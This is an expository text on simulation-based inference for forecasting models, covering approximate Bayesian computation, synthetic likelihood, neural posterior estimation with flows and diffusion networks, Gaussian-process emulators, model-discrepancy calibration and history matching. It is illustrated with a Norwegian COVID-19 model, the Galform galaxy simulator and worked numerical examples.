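Norway's public health institute and its partners used a sequential version of approximate Bayesian computation to fit a forecasting model during the first two years of the pandemic. In *A real-time regional model for COVID-19*, Engebretsen, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues (2023) describe fitting 94 regional transmission parameters to daily hospital admissions and positive tests in 11 counties. Each round produced 1,000 parameter sets, and the 80th percentiles of their distances became the tolerances for the next round. With a single distance for the whole country, Oslo and the neighbouring county of Viken dominated the fit. With separate distances for every county, a parameter set would have been very unlikely to improve on all of them at once. As a compromise, the team used four distances, one for admissions and one for tests in Oslo and Viken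 combined, and the same two for the remaining counties.

The standard sequential algorithm still did not converge in time to be useful. The team therefore fitted the epidemic in four successive periods, starting each new fit from the 1,000 simulated epidemics that had survived the previous one. This loses some of the dependence between past and present parameters, and Engebretsen and colleagues had not established whether the method converges in theory. For the latest period they also fitted each county separately and used those posteriors as priors for the joint fit. This uses the same data twice, which would normally make the intervals too narrow, but they found the three-week-ahead forecasts well calibrated. Calibration is a more relevant test of a forecasting model than theoretical purity, though it does not show that the individual transmission parameters are right.

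Forecasting from a sample of kept θ values takes little extra work. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) refits a random epidemic simulator to each successive window of data, keeps 1,000 values, and simulates the epidemic forward from them. Because each forecast path is one random run, the spread of the paths reflects both uncertainty about θ and the randomness of the epidemic.

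### Synthetic likelihood

Simon Wood's method, from *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems* (2010), has no tolerance. At each θ, the analyst runs the simulator many times, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the simulated statistics, and assumes that the statistics follow a normal distribution. The log-likelihood of the observed statistics is then, apart from a constant,

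−½ (s_obs − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (s_obs − μ) − ½ log det Σ

The first term is the distance used in the simulated method of moments, with the optimal weights recomputed at every θ. The second term penalises values of θ that fit only because their output varies so much that almost any data would fit. An ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm can use this formula in place of the true likelihood. Wood used this approach to study fluctuations in blowfly populations from a classic series of laboratory experiments.

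In the test case the statistic is normal, so the method approaches the exact posterior as the number of runs at each θ grows. A few hundred runs can be enough to estimate the means and covariance matrix of ten statistics, whereas ABC needs runs in which all ten match the observed values at once. But a chain of 10,000 steps with 100 runs at each step still takes a million runs.

Assuming normality is reasonable for averages over many periods or people, but it can fail badly for the outcome of a single process that either takes off or does not. Suppose one infected person arrives in a town of 1,000, each early case infects two others on average, and infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. About half of such epidemics die out after a few cases, and the other half infect around 800 people. The mean and standard deviation are both about 400, so the normal approximation makes 400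 the most likely outcome, although almost no epidemic ends there. A growth simulator in which some runs stagnate and others explode has the same problem, and taking logarithms would not remove the two peaks. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (Rosso and Mayo, 2025) describes later methods that replace the normal distribution with a neural network, which can represent distributions with two peaks.

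### When ABC is the right choice

ABC works best with a fast simulator and one to three informative statistics. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (Kypraios, 2026) gives an ideal case, an epidemic in a well-mixed population where only the total number infected is recorded. That total is a sufficient statistic, so using it loses no information about the parameters. It is also a whole number, so the analyst can require an exact match and avoid the error that comes from accepting approximate ones. In a large population, or after an unlikely outcome, exact matches become too rare for this to be practical.

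Rejection also works when the posterior has an unusual shape, because it assumes nothing about that shape. For the ball that lands 13 metres away, it keeps both the low throws and the high ones. Because every run comes from the prior, the analyst can also store the runs and reuse them. If statisticians revise the data, or the analyst wants to test forecasts from several cut-off dates, the same 500,000 simulated histories can be compared with the new data. A sequential fit must start again, because its later runs are concentrated around the values that matched one data set.

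## Neural estimation

Approximate Bayesian computation discards most simulations, whereas neural estimation uses all of them to train a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The analyst draws many values of θ from the prior, runs the simulator once at each, and stores each θ with the simulated history x. The network takes x as input and outputs a probability distribution over θ, q(θ|x). After training, the network's output for the observed history approximates the posterior.

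Deistler and colleagues recommend starting with this version, called neural posterior estimation, by default. In their ball-throwing example, they trained a network on 1,000 simulated throws. The network then returned a distribution of angles for balls landing at 13, 15 and 16 metres without further simulation.

### Why training leads to the posterior

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the loss, which is the average of −log q(θ|x) over the simulated pairs. A pair adds a lot to the loss if the network gave low probability to the θ that produced x.

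For example, a simulator might have only two possible parameter values, slow growth and fast growth, with fast growth used in 70% of the runs that produced a particular x. If the network gives fast growth a probability q, its average loss at that x is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This equals 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, the true share of fast-growth runs.

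The general argument is similar. Among simulated pairs with the same x, the values of θ follow the posterior p(θ|x), because the analyst drew θ from the prior and x from the simulator. The average loss at that x is therefore

∫ p(θ|x) [−log q(θ|x)] dθ = ∫ p(θ|x) [−log p(θ|x)] dθ + ∫ p(θ|x) log[p(θ|x)/q(θ|x)] dθ

The first term on the right does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since −log u ≥ 1 − u for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1, setting u = q/p shows that this divergence is at least ∫ (p − q) dθ = 1 − 1 = 0, and that it is zero only if q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network returns the exact posterior at every x that the simulator can produce.

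In practice, the network reaches this minimum only approximately, because the number of simulations is finite and the network may be too simple. A network that is too flexible for a small training set can memorise the pairs and become overconfident, so analysts stop training when the loss on held-back simulations stops falling. That loss can be used to rank two networks but not to measure how far either is from the truth, because the first term is unknown.

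The second term becomes very large if q is close to zero where the posterior is not. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026) therefore call it a mass-covering criterion in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*. A network that can output only a normal distribution would cover both possible angles of the thrown ball with one wide hump.

In the one-parameter test case, a normal distribution is all that is needed. Let q(θ|x) have mean a + bx and variance v. The loss is then

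½ log(2πv) + (average of (θ − a − bx)²)/(2v)

Minimising over a and b is an ordinary regression of θ on x. The simulated x has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and covariance 1 with θ, so the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the intercept is 0. The best v is the variance of the residuals, 1 − 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.2. At x = 1, the trained model returns a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, which are the exact posterior mean and variance.

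With 1,000 simulations, the estimated mean at x = 1 has a standard error of about 0.02. Rejection with a kernel of standard deviation 0.05 would keep only about 30 of those runs, giving a standard error of about 0.08. Regression adjustment removes much of this difference. Neural posterior estimation extends the same idea by using every run and fitting the whole shape of the distribution.

### Flows, diffusion and flow matching

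Most posteriors are not normal, so the network needs a more flexible kind of output. The usual choice has been a normalising flow. It takes a random draw u from a standard normal distribution and passes it through an invertible function whose shape depends on x. In the test case, the function is θ = 0.8x + 0.447u. A curved function can produce other shapes, because probability thins out where the function stretches the line and piles up where it squeezes it. Since the function is invertible, the network can also recover u from any θ and compute the density exactly:

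q(θ|x) = (standard normal density at u) · |du/dθ|

At x = 1 and θ = 0.8, u is 0 and the density is 0.399/0.447 = 0.892, which matches the exact posterior. A real flow chains many such functions. With several parameters, a common design transforms them one at a time, and each transformation depends on x and the earlier parameters.

A flow is also limited by being continuous and invertible. It cannot split one hump into two separate ones, so a flow fitted to the ball's two angles leaves a thin strip of probability connecting them. Rosso and Mayo list sharp, multi-peaked and heavy-tailed posteriors as difficult for flows.

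Diffusion networks do not have this requirement. The analyst adds random noise of varying strength to the θ from each simulated pair and trains the network to recover the original θ from the noisy value, the noise level and x. To draw from the posterior, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the network's estimate of θ at each step. In the test case, with noise of variance s², the best estimate is a weighted average of the noisy value and 0.8x, with weight 0.2/(0.2 + s²) on the noisy value and the rest on 0.8x. When the noise is strong, the estimate depends almost entirely on the data, and as the noise fades, the value settles at a particular draw.

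In flow matching, a closely related method, the analyst draws a straight line from a random noise value to each simulated θ and trains the network to predict the direction of travel at points along the line. Many lines can pass through the same point, so the network learns their average direction for the given x. To draw a new θ, the analyst starts from random noise and follows the learned directions.

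The newer networks are slower to sample from than normalising flows, because they need many passes to produce a draw instead of one. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) tested six variants on a two-parameter problem. After one to three hours of training, drawing 10,000 values took between 5 and 42 seconds on one graphics processor. These times are negligible next to a simulator that takes an hour per run. Computing a density is also slow with these networks, which matters when an algorithm needs the density thousands of times.

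### Posterior, likelihood or ratio

The network can learn the likelihood, or the ratio of the likelihood to the evidence, instead of the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo then uses the learned function and the prior to sample from the posterior.

| Target | Getting the posterior | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, p(θ\|x) | Directly, in milliseconds with a flow | Long histories, many data sets, simulators that sometimes crash |
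| Likelihood, p(x\|θ) | Markov chain Monte Carlo, in seconds or minutes | A few statistics, many independent observations, disputed priors |
| Ratio, p(x\|θ)/p(x) | Markov chain Monte Carlo, in seconds or minutes | Long histories with many independent observations or disputed priors |

To learn the ratio, the analyst trains a classifier on two equally large sets of pairs. In one set, each x comes from a run at its own θ. In the other, the analyst has shuffled the pairs, so that θ and x come from different runs. The best possible classifier gives a pair the probability

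d = p(x|θ) / (p(x|θ) + p(x))

of being a true match, so d/(1 − d) is the ratio. In the test case at x = 1, d is 0.75 for θ = 0.8 and 0.31 for θ = 0. At θ = 0.8 the ratio is 3.08, and multiplying it by the prior density of 0.290 gives the posterior density of 0.892 again. Classifiers are also cheaper to train. According to Deistler and colleagues, each training step typically takes a half to a third of the arithmetic of the other two methods.

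A likelihood network learns to produce histories, which is hard when x contains hundreds of numbers, whereas a posterior network only has to describe a handful of parameters. But a posterior network has the prior built in, and the prior can change the forecast. For the research law on a steady path, the median time to explosion was 3.8 years under one prior for λ and 6.3 years under another. With a likelihood or ratio network, a reader who rejects the analyst's prior can substitute another without running new simulations, as long as the training runs covered the values the new prior favours.

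Estimating the likelihood or the ratio also suits data sets of many independent observations. With data on 500 independent firms, a likelihood network can train on one simulated firm at a time, and the analyst then adds up the 500 log-likelihoods. A posterior network has to train on sets of up to 500 simulated firms for each θ.

Posterior estimation handles simulator crashes better than likelihood estimation. A growth simulator may overflow when growth explodes, and an analyst training a posterior network can simply drop those runs, because none of them could have produced the observed history. Dropping them biases a likelihood network. If half of the runs at some θ crash and are discarded, the network gives the remaining histories twice the probability it should, and the posterior shifts towards parameters that often crash. Deistler and colleagues advise using posterior estimation if more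 than 1% of parameter values cause failures and those values lie close together.

### One training run or several rounds

A trained posterior network can process any new data set with very little computation. This property is called amortisation, because the initial computation is spread over every later use. Deistler and colleagues demonstrate it on a simplified model of two merging black holes. After 75,000 simulations, their network could estimate the two masses from any new pair of signals, each with 8,192 readings. Amortisation helps most when observations keep arriving, as they do at gravitational-wave detectors.

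When there is only one data set, much of that effort goes into histories unlike the observed one. Sequential training concentrates on the relevant region:

1. Draw θ from the prior, run the simulator, and train the network.
2. Give the network the observed data to obtain a rough posterior.
3. Draw new values of θ from the rough posterior, run the simulator at those values, and train the network again.
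4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the posterior stops changing.

As in sequential approximate Bayesian computation, the new values of θ no longer follow the prior, so without a correction each round counts the data again. Suppose the first round finds the exact posterior in the test case, with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. Training on new runs with θ drawn from that posterior gives a mean of 0.89 and a variance of 0.11, and another round gives 0.92 and 0.08, although there are no new data.

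One correction weights each pair in the loss by p(θ)/p̃(θ), where p̃ is the distribution from which the analyst drew θ. This restores the right target, but the weights can vary widely. In the test case, about one draw in 270 falls below −0.4, and each of those has more than 46 times the weight of a draw at 0.8, so a few runs can dominate the training. Early sequential methods that modified the loss were often numerically unstable for similar reasons.

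A more recent approach, which Deistler and colleagues call truncated, draws θ from the prior but rejects values outside the region where the rough posterior is appreciable. The remaining draws are still in proportion to the prior, so the ordinary loss is correct. The benefit depends on how broad the prior is. If the prior in the test case had a standard deviation of 10, only about 16% of it would lie within four posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean, so truncation would make the runs about six times as useful. With three such parameters, the factor would be about 250. With the original prior, it would be only 1.2. Likelihood networks need no correction, because p(x|θ) does not depend on how the analyst chose θ.

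Sequential training can fail if the first round has too few runs, because the rough posterior may miss the right region and later rounds may never return to it. Deistler and colleagues therefore suggest running more of the simulations early. The resulting network also works only for the data set it was trained for, so checking it on hundreds of artificial histories would mean repeating the whole procedure for each one.

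### Benchmarks

*Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues, 2021), the standard comparison of these methods, uses ten tasks whose likelihood can be computed, so that each method can be compared with a trustworthy reference posterior. Neural methods generally did better than approximate Bayesian computation, sequential training generally needed fewer simulations for the same accuracy, and flows beat an older kind of network that outputs a mixture of normal distributions. No method was best on every task, some tasks left a lot of room for improvement, and the ranking depended heavily on the measure of accuracy.

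Later studies commonly use the classifier two-sample test, in which a classifier tries to distinguish draws from the estimated posterior from draws from the reference posterior. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it is always right. In the one-parameter test case, a posterior of the right width centred two standard deviations from the reference mean would score 0.84. One with the right mean but a variance of 0.3 instead of 0.2 would score 0.55, so a posterior can score close to 0.5 even when its variance is off by 50%.

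The main change since 2021 has been the move from normalising flows to diffusion and flow matching. The table gives the scores Amerio reports for five of the benchmark tasks after 30,000 simulations. SimFormer is a diffusion network that Manuel Gloeckler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It learns the joint distribution of parameters and data, so the analyst can treat any part of either as known.

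| Task | Posterior estimation with the sbi package | SimFormer | Amerio's best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescent-shaped peaks, 2 parameters | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Linear model with normal noise, 10 parameters | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixture of a wide and a narrow normal, 2 parameters | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes, 10 parameters | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Four sharp-edged peaks, 5 parameters | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

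The biggest gain is on the posterior with four peaks. With 100,000 simulations, the older method scored 0.74 on it, compared with 0.57 for SimFormer and 0.53 for Amerio's best variant. With 10,000 simulations, even Amerio's best variant did worse, scoring 0.66.

These figures are probably optimistic for the newer networks. Amerio took the other methods' scores from earlier publications, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Amerio also used the score to pick the best variant for each task and simulation budget, which a forecaster can't do without a reference posterior. With 10,000 simulations, one diffusion variant scored 0.83 on the mixture task, while the best variant scored 0.51. For a smooth posterior with a single peak and at most ten parameters, Amerio considers a normalising flow good enough and quicker to train.

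A small network is enough for some problems. Kypraios used one that outputs a log-normal distribution to estimate the transmission rate of an epidemic from the total number infected. Its results closely matched reference posteriors, and it worked for population sizes that were not in its training set. Kypraios used the same approach to estimate separate transmission rates within and between households, a problem for which the exact likelihood generally can't be computed.

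Free software makes it easy to try several of these methods on the same stored simulations. The most comprehensive package is sbi, described in *sbi reloaded* (Boelts, Deistler and colleagues, 2024). It covers all three targets and runs on PyTorch, a machine-learning library. BayesFlow specialises in amortised posterior estimation and learns its own summary statistics. The swyft package estimates ratios for one or two parameters at a time, which avoids learning the full joint posterior. Users of JAX, another numerical library, can use sbijax or Amerio's GenSBI. Deistler and colleagues advise using more than one method on important problems, since disagreement between the results can reveal a mistake.

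### Fitting a single history

Amortisation is useful for testing even when there is only one real data set, as in forecasting the world economy, because the analyst can run the network on hundreds of artificial histories with known parameters. The analyst can also cut the stored simulations short at earlier dates and train a new network for each cut-off. Deistler and colleagues say that training often takes only minutes for a moderate number of parameters and statistics.

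When there is only one real history to fit, the network needs to be accurate for histories like that one, but the training loss averages over every history the prior can generate. If only one in a hundred simulated histories resembles the real one, a training set of 10,000 contains about 100 such examples, and the network could be inaccurate on them without much effect on the loss. A narrower, well-justified prior or a sequential method helps.

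Three annual series over 70 years contain 210 numbers. Before giving them to the network, the analyst can reduce them to a few chosen statistics or add a second network that learns to compress them. Deistler and colleagues suggest recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, and warn that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, may need too many simulations. Rosso and Mayo note that flows usually expect inputs of a fixed length, so missing years are awkward to handle. If the gaps are known in advance, the simplest fix is to delete the same years from every simulated history. SimFormer can handle missing values directly.

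If the data record the simulator's full state each year, the analyst can also break the history into single steps, as in the easy likelihood for the research law. One simulated run of 70 years then supplies 70 training examples. *Compositional simulation-based inference for time series* (2024) develops this idea and tests it on simulators of predators and prey, epidemics and fluid flow. But small errors accumulate when the steps are combined. If the network overstates the log-likelihood of one θ relative to another by 0.05 a year, the odds between them are wrong by a factor of 33 after 70 years.

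The number of simulations is often the tightest constraint. Deistler and colleagues report that most successful applications have used at least a few thousand. In the 106 published applications they collected, the number of simulations had no significant correlation with the number of parameters, so there is no simple rule for how many to run. At an hour per run, 5,000 simulations take 208 days on one machine, or about two days on 100 machines, since the runs are independent. When only a small number of simulations is feasible, one option is a tabular foundation model, a general-purpose network already trained to make predictions from tables. It takes the simulated pairs as a table and needs no further training, but it returns results more slowly than a specially trained network and may be less accurate when simulations are plentiful.

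The most dangerous case for a forecaster is an observed history unlike any in the training set. The proof that training leads to the posterior covers only histories that the simulator can produce, and the loss does not constrain the output for any others. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a gust of wind that carries the ball farther than any simulated throw. The network can then return a confident and meaningless answer, rather than a very wide distribution or the angle that throws the ball farthest. Even the exact posterior would not reveal the problem. In the one-parameter test case, an observation of x = 10 lies about nine standard deviations above the average of the simulations, yet the posterior variance is still 0.2.

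As with regression adjustment, the analyst should therefore check that the observed statistics lie among the simulated ones. Checking each statistic separately can miss a mismatch. Suppose two statistics have a correlation of 0.95 across the simulations, and the observed value is 1.5 standard deviations above average for one and 1.5 below for the other. Each value looks ordinary, but their difference is more than nine standard deviations from its average. A density network trained on the simulated x alone can detect such combinations.

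If the mismatch is mild, the analyst can give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power β below 1. In the test case, β = 0.5 changes the posterior mean from 0.8 to 0.67 and the variance from 0.2 to 0.33. Sun and colleagues train a single network that takes β as an extra input, so the analyst can see how the posterior changes with β without retraining. Lowering β guards against overconfidence, but it can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

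## Emulators and history matching

At 20 hours per run, the 5,000 simulations that a neural method might need would take more than 11 years on one machine. For a simulator this slow, the analyst can instead use a few hundred runs to build an emulator and search the parameter space with it. Like a likelihood network, an emulator predicts the simulator's output from θ, and the stated uncertainty of each prediction grows with distance from the nearest runs.

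### A Gaussian process through the runs

The traditional emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any runs, the analyst assumes that the output at each θ is normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², and that outputs at nearby values of θ are correlated. A common choice for the correlation is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the two values and ℓ is a length scale. After n runs with outputs y, the usual rules for normal distributions give the output at an untried θ. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, write it as

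prediction = m + k′K⁻¹(y − m)
variance = σ² − k′K⁻¹k

K is the matrix of covariances among the n runs, and k lists the covariances between those runs and the untried θ.

In the one-parameter test case, the simulator's average output is θ. Suppose the analyst has only two runs, with outputs of 0.3 at θ = 0.3 and 1.7 at θ = 1.7, and sets m = 0, σ² = 1 and ℓ = 1. At θ = 1, midway between them, each run gets a weight of 0.57. The prediction is 1.14 with a variance of 0.11, or a standard deviation of 0.33, so the true value of 1 is less than half a standard deviation away. At θ = 0.3 the variance is zero, because the output there is known.

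At θ = 4, far from both runs, the prediction falls back towards m. It is 0.13 with a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 4, nearly four standard deviations away. The stated uncertainty is only as reliable as the assumptions about m and σ², so many analysts replace the constant m with a fitted trend. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in *Galaxy Formation*, used cubic polynomials for the broad shape of the output and a Gaussian process for local departures from it.

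Each parameter usually has its own length scale, and a long one means the output hardly changes with that parameter. Analysts estimate the length scales from the runs, and Collins and colleagues recommend carrying the uncertainty in those estimates into the predictions, especially when there are few runs.

### Designing and checking the runs

Analysts choose the runs with a space-filling design, such as the Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and places one run in each slice. A grid would need too many runs, since three values for each of ten parameters already makes 59,049. A common rule of thumb is ten runs per parameter, though a simulator that responds sharply to its parameters needs more. The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so 3,000 runs need about 1,000 times as much as 300,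 but this rarely matters when each simulator run takes hours.

Many forecasting simulators draw random numbers, so two runs at the same θ differ. The analyst then adds a "nugget", an extra variance that stops the emulator from passing exactly through every noisy output. Because the emulator predicts the average output, the analyst must also include the variance of a single run when comparing a prediction with the data.

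A simulator that returns 70 annual values needs more than one emulator. The common method, as Collins and colleagues describe it, uses principal component analysis to find a few typical patterns in the simulated histories, represents each history as a weighted sum of those patterns, and emulates the weights. Dropping the other patterns leaves an error that further runs cannot remove, so the analyst has to include it in the stated variance. Keeping too many patterns can also make predictions worse, because the later ones are often mostly noise.

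Thresholds are harder to emulate, because a standard Gaussian process assumes that the output is about equally smooth everywhere. It would draw a gentle slope across a jump like the one from full employment to lasting unemployment in Mark-0. Regression trees can represent jumps, but they fit smooth regions more crudely. Sometimes emulating a different output is enough. In the research law, the time to explosion T goes to infinity as λ falls to β, but 1/T = (λ − β) · g_A · 10^λ passes smoothly through zero, so it is much easier to emulate.

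The analyst should check the emulator on simulator runs that were not used to fit it. About 95% of those runs should fall within two of the emulator's standard deviations from its prediction. Collins and colleagues advise comparing several kinds of emulator, since none is best for every simulator. They leave out neural networks because their uncertainty estimates are less reliable in many practical settings.

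### Allowing for a wrong simulator

Replacing the simulator with an emulator solves the problem of speed, but the simulator may still be wrong. Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a calibration model that includes this error explicitly:

xₜ = f(t, θ) + δ(t) + eₜ

Here xₜ is the observation under condition t, such as a year or a place, and f(t, θ) is the simulator's output at the true θ. The discrepancy δ(t) is the gap between the simulator and reality that remains even at the true θ, and eₜ is measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave both f and δ Gaussian-process priors. They wanted predictions that allowed for every source of uncertainty and corrected for simulator errors revealed by the data. They illustrated the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Siberia.

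In many later analyses, the statistician fits the emulator to the runs first and holds it fixed while estimating θ and δ. This takes less computation and stops errors in one part of the model from distorting the other.

Unlike measurement error, the discrepancy does not average away. In the one-parameter test case, a discrepancy with variance 0.25 has the same effect after one observation as the kernel of standard deviation 0.5 had in approximate Bayesian computation. If 100 observations average 1 and all share the same discrepancy, the posterior standard deviation of θ is about 0.45, compared with 0.05 for an analyst who assumes the simulator is right. Including the discrepancy therefore avoids the false precision Beven complained about, without GLUE's arbitrary score.

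However, the analyst now has to specify the discrepancy, with only limited information from the data. The mogp-emulator documentation, in its *Discussion* of model discrepancy, describes δ as a tool that has no true value of its own and represents a very complicated difference in a simple way.

### The simple machine

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) gives the best-known illustration of the difficulty, using a machine that turns effort into work. The simulator leaves out friction and predicts that work is θ times effort, but the real machine produces 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort). The true value of θ is 0.65, the efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters.

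O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the frictionless simulator by ordinary regression, without a discrepancy term. The table gives the estimates of θ, with standard deviations in brackets, for observations spread over three ranges of effort.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
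| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91, so more data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The estimate also depends on the effort levels at which the observations were made, because friction matters more at high effort.

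Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy δ with mean zero made the posterior much wider and stopped it from getting worse as data accumulated, but it still missed the true θ of 0.65. This happened because θ and δ are confounded. For any θ, setting δ to the real output minus the simulator's output gives a perfect fit. At an effort of 4, the real machine produces 2.17 units of work. With θ = 0.65 the simulator gives 2.60, so δ must be −0.43. With θ = 0.565 it gives 2.26, so δ is only −0.09, and it stays within 0.1 of zero over the whole range from 0 to 4. Both pairs fit perfectly, so the prior decides between them, and a prior concentrated on small discrepancies around zero favours the wrong θ.

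According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), statisticians pointed out the problem in the published discussion of the Kennedy and O'Hagan paper that introduced the method. Collins and colleagues note that the prior for the discrepancy can influence the posterior for θ no matter how much data the analyst collects.

Predictions are more reliable than parameter estimates, but only within the range of the data. O'Hagan's predictions with the discrepancy, fitted to data at efforts between 0 and 4, were accurate at an effort of 1.5 and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, more observations did not help. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, similarly describe the method as unreliable for calibration but more robust for predicting the physical response. Far from the data, a Gaussian-process discrepancy returns to zero,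 so the prediction depends only on the simulator, whose θ may be wrong. Forecasts always extend beyond the dates of the data, and forecasts of unprecedented growth also extend beyond the conditions the data cover.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only when they used knowledge about friction to set realistic priors on the discrepancy, δ. In O'Hagan's version, δ and its slope are zero at zero effort, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer can defend those constraints without seeing the data, but a growth forecaster may not even know the sign of a simulator's error in an economy unlike any on record.

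### Ruling out parameter values

History matching avoids some of these difficulties by asking a weaker question, namely which values of θ the data clearly rule out. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a model of a reservoir until it reproduces past production and pressure. For each θ and each output, the analyst computes the implausibility:

I(θ) = |x − predicted x| / √(observation variance + emulator variance + discrepancy variance)

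This is the gap between data and prediction in standard deviations, counting every known source of error. Analysts typically discard θ if I exceeds 3, because any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. The search proceeds in waves:

1. Run the simulator at values spread over the whole parameter space and fit an emulator to each chosen output.
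2. Compute the implausibility at a very large number of values of θ, which is quick because only the emulators run, and discard the implausible ones.
3. Run the simulator at new values spread over the remaining region, and fit new emulators to that region alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the emulator variance is small compared with the other two variances, or until no values are left.

A large emulator variance makes I small, so the method keeps any θ that the emulator is too uncertain to rule out. Each wave reduces that uncertainty. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) explains that new runs are packed more densely into a smaller region, and that the effects of weaker parameters are easier to detect once the dominant ones have a narrower range. In a later study of the same simulator, *Constraints on galaxy formation models from the galaxy stellar mass function* (2016), the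 researchers also checked at each wave whether they could now emulate outputs that had been too irregular before.

In the one-parameter test case, suppose the observation variance is 0.25, the emulator variance is 0.11 (as midway between the two runs above), the discrepancy variance is 0.25, and the emulator's mean prediction at θ is θ. The total variance is 0.61, with a square root of 0.78, so values of θ within 3 × 0.78 = 2.34 of the observation, from −1.34 to 3.34, are not ruled out. If later waves reduced the emulator variance to almost zero, the range would shrink only to −1.12 to 3.12. Narrowing it further would require better data or a better simulator.

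History matching produces a set of values without assigning them probabilities. In the example, both θ = 1 and θ = 3.3 remain, although 3.3 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean of the exact posterior. The share of remaining values that produce some outcome, such as an explosion, is therefore not the probability of that outcome. Vernon and colleagues recommend history matching even to analysts who want a posterior, to remove regions of negligible probability before a full Bayesian calibration.

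The set can also be empty. Suppose the search covers θ from −4 to 4 and the observation is x = 10. Even the best value, θ = 4, has an implausibility of 7.7, so every value is ruled out, whereas the exact posterior for the same observation showed no problem. An empty set means that the simulator is further from reality than the stated discrepancy allows, or that the data or their stated errors are wrong. With more than one output, the set can also be empty because no single θ matches them all.

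However, checking one output at a time is a lenient test. In the example where growth averaged 1% in one half of the record and 3% in the other, the J-statistic rejected a constant drift. With the same standard errors of 0.6 points and no discrepancy, history matching would keep every drift between 1.2% and 2.8%, because each is within three standard errors of both halves.

### A galaxy simulator with 17 inputs

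Vernon and colleagues applied the method to Galform, a galaxy formation simulator developed at Durham University. It has 17 uncertain inputs, such as the rate at which cold gas turns into stars, and one run takes about 20 hours. The data were two luminosity functions, which give the number of galaxies at each brightness, one in blue light and one in red.

The discrepancy was divided into three parts. The first covered nine inputs that could not be varied in the first three waves because of a coding problem. The second covered the unknown arrangement of dark matter and was estimated by comparing 40 sections of the simulated universe. The third was a cosmologist's judgement of how far the complete simulator might be from the real universe, including how its errors in different outputs would be related.

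| Wave | Simulator runs | Outputs emulated | Inputs in each emulator | Share of original space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993 | 7 | 5 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,414 | 11 | 8 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 11 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,011 | 11 | 10 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 2,000 | none | none | 0.039% |

None of the 993 runs in the first wave matched the data acceptably. The team stopped emulating after the fourth wave, when the emulator variance had fallen below the combined variance of the discrepancy and the observations. In the fifth wave, they tested the remaining region with 2,000 runs of the simulator itself. Of these, 306 met a stricter cutoff of 2.5, and they fitted better than any the cosmologists had found before. Plain rejection, which draws inputs at random from the original ranges, would have succeeded about once in 2,600 runs. Finding 306 matches would therefore have taken roughly 800,000 runs, about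 100 times the 8,038 in the table.

The team's rule for discarding inputs was more cautious than a cutoff of 3 on the highest implausibility across the outputs. In the first three waves, they ignored the highest implausibility, which a single inaccurate emulator could inflate, and discarded an input only if the second highest exceeded 2.7 or the third highest exceeded 2.3. From the third wave they added a joint test on all the outputs.

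The surviving 0.039% of inputs stretched surprisingly far in some directions, so there was considerable equifinality, meaning that quite different inputs fit the data about equally well. Doubling the discrepancy variance, which the cosmologist set by judgement, would keep more inputs, and the team tested how sensitive the results were to this judgement. The 306 runs show that Galform can reproduce the luminosity functions, but matching past data does not test its predictions.

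### Recent work

Some newer methods address errors in timing. If a simulated epidemic has the right peak two weeks late, an ordinary comparison shows two large errors, one at each peak. The elastic calibration that Collins and colleagues describe first stretches or squeezes the time axis until the simulated curve lines up with the observed one, then compares the aligned curves and, separately, the amount of stretching. For a growth simulator, this would distinguish an acceleration of the wrong size from one in the wrong decade.

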